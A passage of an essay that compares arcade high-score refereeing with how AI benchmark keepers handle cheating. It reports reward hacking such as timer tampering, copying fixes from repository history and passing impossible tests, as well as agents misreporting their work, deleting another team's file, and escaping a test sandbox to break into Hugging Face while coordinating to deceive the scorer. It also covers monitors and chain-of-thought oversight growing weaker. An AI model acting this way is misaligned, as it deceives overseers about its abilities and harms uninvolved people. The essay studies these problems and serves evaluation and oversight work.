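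s = (a − r) / |w − r|

where *a* is the agent's score, *r* is the score from random play and *w* is the human world record. Earlier researchers had used the score of a much weaker human player in place of *w*.

On Asteroids, random play earns about 1,009 points, the older human baseline is 47,389 and the record is 10,506,650. An agent that scores 47,389 therefore rates 100 percent by the old measure and 0.44 percent by the new one. Across all the games, the median world record was about 4,400 percent of the old human level, compared with 200 percent for Rainbow. This is good evidence that agents should not have been called "superhuman" for beating the old baseline. Agents have since improved a great deal. Fan reports that Agent57, from 2020, averages 125.92 percent of the world records, though an agent can have a high average and still do poorly on many games.

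World records have the same problems here as in the arcade, however, because some come from very long games. Seven of the 58 records are exactly 999,999 or 1,000,000, which suggests the players reached the end of the counter or stopped at a round number. The table lists the scores as of 25 July 2019, without players' names or settings, so readers have to consult Twin Galaxies to learn how someone set a record.

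Learning agents also run into score rollover. When an agent reaches a million points on Asterix, its score returns to zero and the emulator gives it a reward of minus one million. An agent that plays almost perfectly can therefore finish with a lower score than a weaker one. Toromanoff and colleagues found the same fault in Video Pinball and Defender, and recommended ignoring such huge negative rewards.

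### Verdicts on the Atari and CoastRunners agents

No record-keeper has ruled on these agents, but most of the verdicts follow from the wording of the three arcade tests.

| Strategy | Progress test (Twin Galaxies) | Risk test (MARP) | Limit test (TASVideos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners: circling in the lagoon | Fails: the boat could finish the course | Fails: no movement towards the finish | Fails, unless the race has a time limit |
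| Q*bert: baiting an enemy | Fails | Fails: constant danger, but the agent has abandoned the level | Fails: each death pays for another life |
| Q*bert: the blinking platforms | Passes as worded: the game doesn't let the agent advance | Unclear: the level is already complete | Fails, unless the bug stops by itself |
| Kangaroo: staying on the first level | Fails | Fails | Fails: the loop has no natural end |
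| Atlantis: surviving indefinitely | Passes, if the agent keeps clearing waves | Doubtful: the agent is in almost no danger | Fails: there is no highest possible score |

The leeching rule doesn't cover the blinking platforms, so a referee would have to reject the score under the separate ban on glitches.

### Scoring by efficiency in ARC-AGI-3

Some newer game-based tests give no credit for accumulated points. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small puzzle games without instructions, so the agent must work out the rules and the goal. It sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Each game has several levels, which the agent must complete in order.

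The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines the score for a completed level as

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where *a* is the number of actions the agent used and *h* is a human baseline. To set the baseline, ten members of the public try each game for the first time. The foundation ranks those who complete a level by their number of actions and takes the upper median, which would be third place out of four or five. This is a more modest standard than a world record, and it suits a test of how quickly someone learns an unfamiliar game.

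An agent that matches the baseline scores 1, and one that needs twice as many actions scores 0.25. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. The score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent can't make up for unfinished levels by being fast on the early ones. In official tests, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human median number of actions for a level, because by then it could earn only about 4 percent of the level's score.

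Circling in a lagoon would use up actions here and earn nothing, but the score can still reward a shortcut. In the foundation's hypothetical example, people need 20 actions to finish a level and an agent finds a way to do it in two. Without a cap, squaring the ratio would give that level 100 times the normal full score. The cap prevents this, though the foundation's text puts the maximum at 115 percent while its formula, which squares 1.15, allows 132 percent. Under either maximum, the agent still gets full credit for the exploit. Like the limit of three visits to a doorway in P.O.W., the cap restricts how much the technique can earn but doesn't settle whether it is legitimate.

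The foundation also looked for weaknesses before releasing the games, which arcade record-keepers could rarely do. It ran up to a million random actions in each game. It wanted random play to win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, except on the introductory levels, where it tolerated lucky wins.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that only actions in the game count, so an agent can think indefinitely without penalty. The foundation chose this rule to penalize blind trial and error. The leading entry in its 2025 preview contest still relied heavily on search. It learned which actions would change the picture and scored 12.58 percent.

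The hardest condition to enforce is that the agent must be new to the game. The foundation released a program that scores 100 percent on all 25 public games by replaying human solutions, to show that high scores on those games can be meaningless. It excludes public-game scores from its official leaderboard and keeps the other 110 games private.

Atari researchers had faced a similar problem. An unmodified Atari game responds identically to identical inputs, so an agent could memorize a good sequence of actions. The remedy in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* was to make the game repeat the agent's previous action at random. Toromanoff and colleagues adopted it, and in their tests the game did this a quarter of the time. A memorized sequence with 20 changes of action would then run intact only about three times in a thousand.

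Teams have since reported very high scores on the public games. For *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran one model on every game, used a second model to rerun the games that scored below 80, and kept the higher score for each. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an agent that won all 183 levels and a weaker model that scored 96.42 after studying the stronger one's manuals. Both teams disclosed their methods, so neither committed fraud. Bedi's second result is more like a tool-assisted run. The foundation provides a separate community leaderboard for self-reported scores.

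Even on the private games, the foundation had to decide what help to allow. At first, it didn't allow harnesses for official scores. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees and remembers. One reason for the rule was that a harness had raised a model's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game but hadn't helped it on another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) objected that the official setup handicapped its model. OpenAI had enabled two settings that let the model keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories.

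By September the foundation was reporting two kinds of result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with a standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9 percent with one that preserves its reasoning. The best official score at launch had been 0.50 percent. These harness settings matter as much as DIP switches on an arcade machine, and the foundation was right to publish both results with clear labels.

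Nothing in the foundation's account suggests that GPT-6 Astra farmed or exploited the games. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. It turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules, which is the kind of ability the test is meant to measure. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has reached 100 percent with the harness that preserves reasoning. In the foundation's separate contest, the winning team scored 72.56 percent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong entry, which ran offline on limited hardware, tested its guesses about each game in short bursts of actions and kept notes on the results.

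A replayed human solution would pass the progress and limit tests, because it heads for the end of each level and then stops. It would also pass the risk test, because it gains nothing by staying in a safe place. The problem is that somebody had already solved the game for the agent, and a referee who watched only the moves couldn't tell.

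## How AI benchmark keepers rule on exploits

Most tests of AI agents now use programming and office work instead of games. The agent gets a task and a computer to work on, and a program usually checks the result. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets a high score in a way the test's designers did not intend. Benchmark keepers, the organizations that run these tests, have had to define cheating, choose remedies, check runs and answer complaints, as arcade record-keepers did. Most of their rules date from 2025 and 2026, and they are still changing.

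### What counts as cheating

METR is an American nonprofit that measures how much work AI models can do on their own. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) described models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or interfering with the task setup. One model, asked to make a program run faster, tampered with the clock that timed it.

An arcade player can normally touch only the joystick and buttons. An AI agent often works on the same computer as the program that scores it, so it can do the equivalent of opening the cabinet and changing the score. Doing so is closer to fraud than to farming, because the agent hasn't done what the score is supposed to record.

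The models could identify this as something users didn't want, and when asked, their answers rejected such strategies. METR compares what a model did with what the user wanted. This standard is much like the "intended spirit" in the Twin Galaxies rule, but it is easier to apply because the task's designers can usually explain what they meant.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used a more literal rule when it tested models on cybersecurity tasks. It counts a run as cheating if the model goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Referees are more likely to agree on whether a model broke this rule than on what a designer intended, but the rule misses any exploit that nobody thought to forbid. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models still cheated by this rule, and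 that most would not admit it when asked.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, has a wider definition, which covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files shared by several teams of programmers. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A rule against leeching wouldn't cover this, since the agent harmed another team's work and earned no extra points.

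Looking up an answer is harder to classify, because human programmers do it routinely. But many coding tests use old bugs whose fixes are already public. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's audit for the coding-tool company Cursor, therefore separates fixes that an agent derived from fixes that it retrieved. Retrieving fixes is farming in much the same sense as lurking in Asteroids. A customer's new bug has no published fix to retrieve, so a score that includes many retrieved fixes overstates how useful the agent would be, even if nobody told it to stay off the web.

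*ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids most of these arguments. It takes ordinary programming tasks and changes the tests so that they contradict the written instructions. If the task is to write a function that adds two and two, a test might require the result to be five. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, so any agent that passes has violated them. The leading models frequently passed, and stronger models generally cheated more.

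The method depends on agents knowing that the instructions take precedence. In ordinary work, a programmer who found such a conflict might reasonably conclude that the instructions were out of date. But nobody has to interpret the run if the keeper clearly states that the instructions take precedence.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) is also designed to detect cheating without a human or AI judge, but its tasks can be solved honestly. The benchmark adds exploits to tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, and a program records whether an agent uses them. The program could miss cheating that relies on a loophole the agent finds on its own.

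### Counting a cheated run as a failure

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model runs. METR fits a curve to a model's results on tasks of different lengths, which has roughly the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half.

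METR's standard scoring counts a run with reward hacking as a failure. Under that rule, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 has a time horizon of about 5.7 hours, according to an AI-generated news report by Smith. Counting the hacks as successes reportedly raises it to about 13 hours, though this figure is less well documented. METR's original research found that horizons were doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the difference between the two scoring rules would equal about eight months of progress.

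A small amount of cheating can produce a gap like this. If *k* is 1, a model with a horizon of 5.7 hours completes about 30 percent of 13-hour tasks. If it passes another 20 percent by cheating, half its runs at that length pass, and its horizon appears to be 13 hours.

Imagine 100 runs, with 40 honest successes, 20 hacks and 40 failures. The success rate is 40 percent if hacks count as failures and 60 percent if they count as successes, and neither number quite matches the model's real ability. Leaving the hacks out gives 50 percent, which is fair only if the model hacks easy and hard tasks equally often. The model might have solved some of the hacked tasks honestly, so counting all 20 as failures probably underrates it a little. MARP faced a similar choice over Rolling Crash, and zeroed the score instead of reducing it. A benchmark keeper can do better than an arcade referee by closing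 the loophole and running the same model again.

The ordinary uncertainty in these estimates is also large. METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks fall between one and four hours, and that their topics are public. One exploitable task would be 7 percent of that group. A comment on the same critique gives Claude Opus 4.5's range as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which contains both figures for GPT-5.4. Adding tasks would narrow these ranges, but it wouldn't remove the effect of counting hacks as successes.

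How often the rule applies depends heavily on the task. METR found that OpenAI's o3 model hacked in about 30 percent of its runs on one set of AI research tasks, where it could see the whole scoring program, but in under 1 percent on a larger and more general set. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the AI risk research institute MIRI, reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, tried to hack in about 80 percent of its attempts at an early version of a test called MirrorCode.

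### Repairing and abandoning SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can fix software. It consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The agent gets a description of the bug and a copy of the project from just before the fix. Tests that the agent doesn't see then check its work.

Programmers keep such projects in a repository, which stores every version of the code. In 2025, people discovered that the copies given to agents still contained later versions, including the fix, and that some agents had looked at them. Members of the SWE-bench team called this an ordinary bug. Their code for removing the later versions had missed some. They corrected it and began building a tool to make the records of runs easier for outsiders to read.

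The team thought that only recent models had used the loophole, perhaps because of how developers had trained them. This would explain why nobody noticed it for so long. Lurking had similarly surprised Atari's engineers.

A fault like this can account for much of a score. IQuest-Coder-V1's developers claimed a score of 81.4 percent, but the model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the history. Counting those answers as failures would lower the score to about 61 percent, which is a lower limit because the model might have fixed some of those bugs unaided.

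After a repair, readers need to know which results came before it. SWE-bench gives version numbers for the standard agent software on one of its leaderboards, but warns that a new number doesn't necessarily mean anything relevant has changed. Joust's default high score was a similarly unreliable guide to the game's version.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores for other reasons. It had helped create the benchmark in August 2024 by having people check tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 27.6 percent of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 percent of the audited tasks had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI also found signs that models had seen the tasks and their solutions in training.

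The audit covered 27.6 percent of the 500 tasks, or 138, and found 59.4 percent of those, or 82, to be faulty. That is at least 16 percent of the whole test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 percent, and Epoch AI's page for the test now labels it "Flawed". By 2026, a developer could gain points for memorized solutions and lose points for correct ones, and closing one loophole in the repository couldn't help with either problem.

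OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but it also uses bugs with public fixes. Jain audited it and found that 63 percent of the successful runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix. Scores dropped sharply after Cursor sealed the repository history and restricted internet access. Cursor has a commercial interest in how coding models rank, but an independent result was similar. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), a programmer's guide to the controls in a stricter edition of the test, reports that this edition cut the score of another model, GLM-5.2, by 21.48 percentage points.

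OpenAI's decision resembles the Japanese practice of closing a ranking, but it bound only OpenAI. Anyone else can still run SWE-bench Verified and publish the result, and a company with a good score has a reason to publish it.

### Telling agents not to cheat

The easiest remedy is to write a rule into the prompt, the instructions given to an agent. Epoch AI, for example, tells models not to modify the tests. In an arcade, a written ban works mainly because players know that a referee may throw out their scores. A rule in the prompt has less effect on agents than one might expect, even though they read it immediately before starting the task.

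MIRI reproduces an experiment in which METR varied the prompt on a task. With the original wording, the model hacked in 80 percent of runs. When METR asked it to use only methods the task's designer likely intended, it hacked in 95 percent. These percentages are consistent with as few as 20 runs for each prompt, in which case the difference is three runs and could easily be chance. But the request clearly didn't stop the hacking.

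A larger experiment had better results. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts, for 1,518 runs. To pass, a model had to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Without a warning, models passed in 41.5 percent of runs but solved the task honestly in only 26.1 percent. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 percent to 8.5 percent.

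That is a large improvement from a few sentences. But eight models still produced cheated passes, and the cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the system that ran the test. Four models cheated more with a warning than without. Some of these increases may be due to chance, because each model made only 23 attempts under each prompt and one additional cheat raises its rate by more than 4 percentage points.

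Publishing a ruling could also teach the trick. MARP members worried about this when Tim Morrow explained how to record games in slow motion, and it may matter more for agents that share their work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too. Most agents also copied a cheat labeled "rejected". When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated.

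On a new task with nothing to copy, 70 percent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent if they had seen an empty record. A keeper who disqualifies a solution should therefore delete it wherever other agents can read it. Arcade sites instead leave recordings up for people to study, which is probably right for people because they have reputations to protect.

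### Checking the runs

An agent's run leaves a transcript, a log of the agent's actions and often its written reasoning. Referees use the transcript to see how the agent got its score, much as MARP uses an input recording. But they can't reproduce the run from it, because a model's output is partly random and the websites it visits change.

Transcripts are also too long and numerous for people to read, so keepers use other AI models to search them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built such a tool and found agents that had obtained published solutions and others that had satisfied the grading program without doing the task. UK AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce false positives, then tested it on examples of cheating that people had already found. It describes the cheating rates it reports as lower limits because the monitor may miss some cases.

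*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of catching agents that cheat on programming problems: an AI judge, an alarm for edits to the test files, and extra tests hidden from the agent. The judge was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous. The hidden tests added very little, perhaps because an agent can fail them through an honest mistake as well as by cheating on the visible tests. The result is encouraging for obvious cheats, but referees mostly need help with doubtful cases.

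Audits can find very different rates of cheating. Kouremetis notes that an earlier government audit found cheating in only 0.3 percent of logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. In the later study, 37.1 percent of passes without a warning involved cheating. Since 41.5 percent of runs passed, about 15 percent of all runs were cheated passes, roughly fifty times the earlier rate. Differences in the models, internet access and the definition of cheating could all have contributed to the gap. A reader can't learn much from a low rate without knowing these details.

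MLPerf, a benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, has a more formal process. It measures how quickly computers train and run AI models. Companies test their own machines, which gives them both the means and a motive to cheat. MLPerf's rules forbid systems from detecting the benchmark and behaving differently. The benchmark also has a closed division, in which everyone uses an equivalent model, and an open division, in which they may change the model.

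Before MLPerf publishes results, the companies that submitted them review each other's submissions and can file objections. Submitters also run compliance tests, some of which check whether a machine is reusing stored answers. Competitors are good reviewers because they know the tricks and lose money if a rival gets away with one, but they might also agree to tolerate a trick that they all use. The process works better for a few dozen companies with engineers to spare than for a test that anyone can run at home.

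A company under test can have a say in what an outside tester publishes, whereas no arcade referee needed a player's approval to publish a ruling. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because METR had received confidential information. Nothing suggests that OpenAI changed the findings, and METR was right to mention the condition at the top of the report.

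Keepers also have to stop agents from leaving the test, because an agent that gets out can do more harm than a leecher who wastes an arcade owner's evening. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym escaped from their offline environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had nothing to do with the test. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the scorer.

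### Private entries on LMArena

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks chatbots by public vote. A visitor asks a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings similar to those in chess. A model rated *d* points above another should win this share of their contests:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a rating of 1,417 for one of them, Maverick, which was enough for second place. The rating belonged to a version tuned for conversation, which Meta's announcement described as an experimental chat version. Meta did not release that version, so people who downloaded Maverick got a different model.

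LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized to please voters, and that Meta had not interpreted the rules as LMArena expected companies to. It published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests, added the released version to the ranking, where it came 32nd, and said it was updating its policies to make evaluations fair and reproducible. In arcade terms, Meta had played on a modified board and submitted the score to the track for original hardware. Unlike Twin Galaxies in the Mitchell case, LMArena could test the unmodified version and settle the matter within days.

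Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, found that LMArena let a few companies test many versions privately and withdraw the scores they didn't like. Meta had tested 27 private versions before Llama 4's release.

An arcade player may play a thousand games and submit only the best, because a high score is understood to be a maximum. A model's rating is meant to estimate its usual performance, so choosing the best of many attempts distorts it. The moderators who investigated Dream's Minecraft runs had to correct for the same kind of selection.

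Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. By the formula above, a model with a real 20-point advantage would win 53 percent of contests, so the error is small in practical terms, but it can raise a model several places where ratings are close together. The keeper can remove the error by discarding the private votes and rating the released model on new ones.

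New votes don't help if the versions really differ. A company can then use private testing to learn what voters like, such as a friendlier tone, and release the version that best fits those preferences. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that Google had received 19.2 percent of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4 percent. In its experiments, training on data from the site improved results by up to 112 percent on ArenaHard, a test made from similar questions. So models trained on the data were probably learning to win on LMArena more than improving in general.

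The paper recommended that LMArena forbid companies from withdrawing scores and limit how many private versions each could test. LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors and that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It said companies could submit as many models as they liked, and that listing models the public couldn't use made no sense. It agreed with some of the paper's suggestions, including one about how the site chooses which models to match against each other.

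LMArena's point about equal access is fair, but a small laboratory is unlikely to have 27 versions to test. Its reason for not listing private models is also sound, but it could publish how many versions each company tried. Some of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which competes in the ranking. They had a stake in the outcome, as did the Donkey Kong players who examined Mitchell's tapes, but in both cases other people could check most of the evidence.

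### Ranking models by how often they cheat

Gray Swan measures cheating, which most keepers try to remove so that they can measure something else. On 1 December 2026 it launched a public record of AI safety tests, one of which covers reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
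|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The scenarios take place in 11 environments. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. If every scenario had a single variant, there would be 125 runs per model, and each cheat would add 0.8 points to a model's rate. No number of cheats would then give a rate of 4.1 percent, so some scenarios must have several variants, or Gray Swan left some runs out.

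Either way, small differences mean little. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, nearly reaching GPT-6.2 Sol's figure at one end and Gemini 4 Neon's at the other. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

These results seem to conflict with *ImpossibleBench*, in which stronger models generally cheated more. The seven models with the lowest rates on the tracker all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models are among the most capable. The most likely explanation is that developers have worked on the problem since 2025. For instance, Claude Opus 5.5's rate is less than a third of Claude Opus 5's. The tests also measure different things, because an honest agent can succeed at an ordinary task but not at an impossible one.

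A published cheating rate is a proxy too, and developers now have a reason to lower it. They could make their models more honest, or they could train them to behave well in situations that look like Gray Swan's. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, which makes the second option harder. Its broad definition of cheating probably also helps, because a model would have to avoid several kinds of misconduct. But a private test is hard for outsiders to check, as Twin Galaxies found with its confidential tapes.

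Gray Swan publishes its data by model and environment, logs changes and invites readers to report errors. It pays for the public tests itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The policy is sensible, though a company that depends on some of the firms it ranks will always face some suspicion. Day and Mitchell had a similar problem at Twin Galaxies, with no written policy.

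### AI remedies and their arcade counterparts

| What AI benchmark keepers do | Arcade counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Count a cheated run as a failure | MARP zeroing the Rolling Crash score | The failure lowers an average over many runs |
| Repair the test | Williams's corrected chips for Joust | Agents can use the same exploit in the next test |
| Stop reporting the test | Japanese keepers closing a ranking | Other organizations can carry on |
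| Forbid cheating in the prompt | A rule against leeching | Some agents break a rule they have just read |
| Search transcripts with an AI monitor | Playing back an input recording | A transcript can't reproduce the run |
| Let competitors inspect each other's entries | Twin Galaxies members judging scores | MLPerf finishes its review before publication |
| List the released model separately | Separate tracks for original hardware and emulators | The keeper can usually test the released model itself |
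| Set tasks that honest agents must fail | Showing that Dragster can't produce 5.51 seconds | The keeper creates the impossibility on purpose |
| Plant exploits to see who uses them | None | Arcade keepers had to wait for players to find exploits |
| Rank competitors by how often they cheat | None | Arcade keepers ruled on scores and banned individuals |
| Confine the agent to the test | None | A player couldn't attack other companies from the cabinet |
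| None | Members voting to remove a disputed score | AI keepers decide for themselves, or with the companies they test |

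## What arcade practice implies for overseeing stronger optimisers

An optimizer is anything that searches for ways to raise a score, such as an arcade player or a program that trains a model. Arcade record-keepers had little money and no legal power, yet they eventually threw out the 5.51-second Dragster race and kept many leaderboards worth competing on. But they had several advantages over the optimizers they dealt with, and AI overseers have only some of them. The record-keepers' success therefore doesn't show that the same methods would work on AI systems that are much better at finding exploits than the people checking them.

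### What helped arcade referees

A MARP referee who doubts a score can replay the same game from its input file. AI transcripts don't allow this, but they often include the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, found that reading this reasoning can catch far more reward hacking than watching only actions and results. The reader was GPT-4o, a weaker model than the o3-mini it was checking.

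This evidence is getting worse, however. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that better basic training improves the ability of OpenAI's models to solve problems without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning can increase their control over what their reasoning shows. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning, whereas an INP file doesn't become harder to read as players improve.

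Arcade referees also had help from rivals who knew the game and wanted to catch cheats. AI developers know each other's tricks at least as well and have more money at stake, which is why MLPerf lets them review each other's entries. But a rival can usually test only the model a developer releases. It can't see how the developer trained that model or what the developer's internal agents do.

The number of submissions depends on whether one counts models or runs. Gray Swan ranks only 20 models, few enough for people to examine each one closely, but each model's result summarizes many runs. Training involves far more runs. Even the small Q*bert experiment of 2018 tested 798 altered agents in every round, and nobody could have refereed all those games.

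Arcade referees had time to write rules because exploits emerged slowly. Asteroids players needed about three months to find a safe place on the screen, and the Barnstorming roof trick didn't appear in print until 2018. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that reward hacking is no longer a collection of separate bugs, partly because models can reason about how people evaluate them. If so, overseers who fix exploits one at a time won't keep up.

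Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, offer a reason to expect worse as agents get more tools. Each tool adds something to check, and so do many pairs of tools, because an agent can misuse the output of one as the input to another. With *T* tools, they put the number of things to check at no less than

T + αT(T − 1)/2

where α is the fraction of pairs that interact. Suppose half of them do, and the keeper builds one check per tool. With five tools there are 10 things to check, and the keeper covers half. With 20 tools there are 115, and the keeper covers 17 percent. But this counts possible faults without considering how much each one matters, and a single good test of the finished work may catch dozens of them.

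Finally, most arcade players cared about their reputations, and Mitchell spent years in court over his. A model has no career to protect, and its developer can replace it within months. The developer does have a reputation, however. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported a comparison of cheating rates under a headline that named the companies that did well.

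### When cheating pays

Suppose cheating brings a gain *g*, the keeper detects it with probability *q*, and a cheat who is caught loses *L*. On average, cheating pays when

g > qL

Here is an example with invented numbers. A false record is worth 100 to a player, who loses 500, mostly in reputation, if caught. The keeper has 100 volunteer hours a month and a careful review takes two hours, so volunteers can review 50 randomly chosen scores. A review catches 80 percent of false scores. If players submit 100 scores a month, the chance *q* that a false score is caught is 0.8 × 50/100, or 0.4.

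| Scores submitted per month | Chance of detection, *q* | Expected penalty, *qL* | Average profit from cheating, *g* − *qL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 200 | −100 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 100 | 0 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 50 | 50 |
| 4,000 | 0.01 | 5 | 95 |

The referees are equally careful in every row, but cheating becomes worthwhile above 200 submissions. At 4,000 submissions, the keeper would need 2,000 hours of reviewing a month, or a penalty of 10,000, to bring cheating back to break-even. Twin Galaxies' submission fees were one attempt to pay for the reviewing hours.

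Most record-keepers check the top scores most closely, which avoids much of the extra work that more submissions would bring. If a false score benefits a player only when it reaches the top ten, the amount of close checking stays the same however many other scores are submitted. AI benchmark maintainers can likewise check a model most closely when it takes first place.

Arcade records also stay up for decades, so a cheat can be caught long after submitting a score. If a false score has a 3 percent chance of exposure each year, the chance over 30 years is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60 percent. The Twin Galaxies dispute system depends on this. AI results go out of date much faster, and few people will bother to investigate a score from a model that nobody uses any more.

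On the other hand, all of a model's runs come from the same model, so one cheated run is evidence about the rest. Suppose a model cheats in 5 percent of its runs, and reviewers read 50 transcripts at random, again catching 80 percent of the cheating they see. They have an 87 percent chance of catching it at least once, whether the model made a thousand runs or a million. If it cheats only once in a thousand runs, the chance falls to about 4 percent. Reading a small sample will therefore probably expose common cheating, but it will usually miss rare cheating, which could still be serious.

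### Who pays the penalty

In an arcade, the same person chose the method, played the game, got the record and served the ban. With AI, the model cheats and a company benefits, so it isn't clear what *L* is or who loses it.

Start with the model. METR normally counts a detected hack as a failure, but a model that couldn't have solved the task honestly would have failed anyway, so it loses nothing by trying. Suppose its chance of solving the task honestly is *p*, and a cheat always passes unless the keeper detects it. Cheating then gives the better expected score whenever

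1 − q > p

If a detected cheat scored zero on a task that the model could solve honestly 10 percent of the time, the keeper would have to detect more than 90 percent of cheats to make honesty the better choice. If a detected cheat lost four marks instead, the expected score from cheating would be (1 − q) − 4q, where q is the share of cheats detected, and detecting just over 18 percent would be enough. Benchmark keepers could easily adopt negative marks, but false accusations would then also penalise honest models more heavily.

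All this assumes that the model weighs marks against risks, which it may not. *Why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, looked at models that misreport their own work. Their reasoning often contains no plan to deceive, just a line such as "Let me summarize what I've done." It is unclear whether this reflects intent or a bad habit. Across many models, those that cheated more as agents also invented more answers to impossible questions, such as ones about a fake software tool, which may point to a habit. Threatening to remove a model from a leaderboard won't do much to change a habit, especially if nobody tells the model about the threat.

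Companies respond to incentives, and they get the credit for high scores. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced that Google was "back as one of the top three labs" after its model scored 53 on an index of benchmarks, 23 points above Google's previous non-Flash model. Nothing suggests that Google did anything improper. But if a model reached such a score partly by exploiting tests, its developer would get the same credit without anyone there having decided to cheat, and could truthfully say that it hadn't known.

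So it makes sense to penalise the company, which chooses how to train the model. But if a company is penalised equally for cheating it reports and cheating that others discover, it has a reason not to look for cheating. A keeper should correct the score in both cases and save the heavier penalty, such as suspension from the ranking, for companies that knew and kept quiet.

### Four ways for a score to fail

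Goodhart's law covers several problems that need different remedies. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). The definitions in the table follow the summary in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020).

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example | What a keeper can do |
|---|---|---|---|
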